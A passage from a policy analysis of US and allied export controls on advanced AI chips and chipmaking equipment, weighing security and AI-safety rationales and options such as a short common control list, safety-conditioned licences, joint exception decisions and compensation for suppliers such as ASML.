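The timing of the rule also invited suspicion, because it came out as Trump was about to meet Xi. An analyst told CNA that the rule could serve as a "fresh bargaining chip". A government that feared a catastrophe would be unlikely to trade away its protection for soybean purchases. According to the Atlantic Council, it isn't clear whether American controls are mainly meant to protect security, raise revenue or help industry. Global Times' *US chip curbs cloud Southeast Asia's AI ambitions as China-ASEAN ties deepen* refers to "so-called national security concerns".

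Washington's June 2026 control on Anthropic's models is the best evidence that the US would accept some cost to its own industry. But that control was temporary, and it restricted who could use finished models rather than what Anthropic could train.

Binding limits on American training runs would be much more convincing, especially if Washington published the conditions under which a Chinese laboratory could buy chips. Martin's finding about heavy costs supports this. The allies would be easier to persuade than Beijing, where even concessions arouse suspicion. Free Malaysia Today's *US-China tech race a challenge for Asean* (2026) reports that many Chinese commentators called Washington's approval of H200 sales a "sophisticated Trojan horse" meant to make China dependent.

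Allies' doubts about whether the United States is sincere about AI safety matter less if the list of controlled items is short. A Dutch official who thinks the safety argument is insincere can still refuse to license an EUV machine for China out of concern about Chinese weapons. Military and safety arguments also both support controls on AI chips and high-bandwidth memory.

Having two reasons for a control could make it last longer. If each reason had a 30 percent chance of losing its force within ten years, and the two were independent, the chance of losing both would be only 9 percent. But this works only if each reason is strong enough to sustain the control by itself, and no ally has yet said it would keep a chip control for safety alone. The two reasons also aren't fully independent. If officials came to see the safety argument as a pretext, they might trust the military argument less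 too.

### Designs for a coalition with mixed reasons

**A short common list** would require the least from members. Belfield would restrict only the best AI chips and the very advanced equipment for making them. He and his co-authors estimated that these chips make up less than 1 percent of all chips made with processes below 7 nanometres.

Experience with financial sanctions supports this approach. CSIS's *The Coordination Gap* finds that the G7 countries' sanctions lists diverge partly because the first rounds use up the valuable targets everyone agrees on. Chip controls may have reached that point, since the members agree about EUV machines but disagree about immersion DUV. A short list would leave DUV decisions to each government, so Washington would have to tolerate some Dutch sales it dislikes, which is the opposite of what the MATCH Act requires.

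**Licences conditional on safety standards** would make the Shanghai laboratory's offer a general rule. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would do much the same for whole countries. The supplier countries could start with a register of who owns the best chips, based on reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC.

Belfield expects objections to the plan. Large chip buyers without serious AI rules, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might resent losing access. The United States would need binding rules for its own developers before it could demand them from others, and Congress would have to allow sales to inspected Chinese buyers. The members could also write standards that no Chinese laboratory was likely to meet, which would in effect continue the old embargo and add administrative work.

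Deciding on exceptions together would stop one government from quietly approving what another had refused. IO+ reports that the Dutch government wants cooperation to stay voluntary. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) instead argues for a shared system backed by binding alliances, because buyers use the gaps between national rules to get around controls.

Whose reasons counted would depend largely on the voting rule. If every member had to approve an exception, as in CoCom, a single government worried about rivalry could block the Shanghai laboratory indefinitely. Under majority voting, the allies could outvote Washington, which would be very unlikely to accept that for chips designed in America. A more realistic first step would be for members to promise to consult before approving anything another member had refused. They would also have to share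 information about their licences, which governments have often been reluctant to do.

**Compensation for suppliers** needs the least agreement about AI or China. In *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, Park (2026) argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs that its controls impose on allied economies. Compensation could take the form of direct payments, subsidised orders or better access to American programmes. *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, suggests that better access to allied markets would gradually make up for lost Korean exports to China.

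Paying allies to comply would be expensive. Replacing even half of ASML's operating profit from China would cost roughly €1.5 billion a year, and Japanese toolmakers would want the same treatment. Congress has shown little interest in paying so far, and the Senate's MATCH Act includes no money for the allies. The payments would also have to last as long as the controls, because a government that complied only for the money would have no reason to continue without it.
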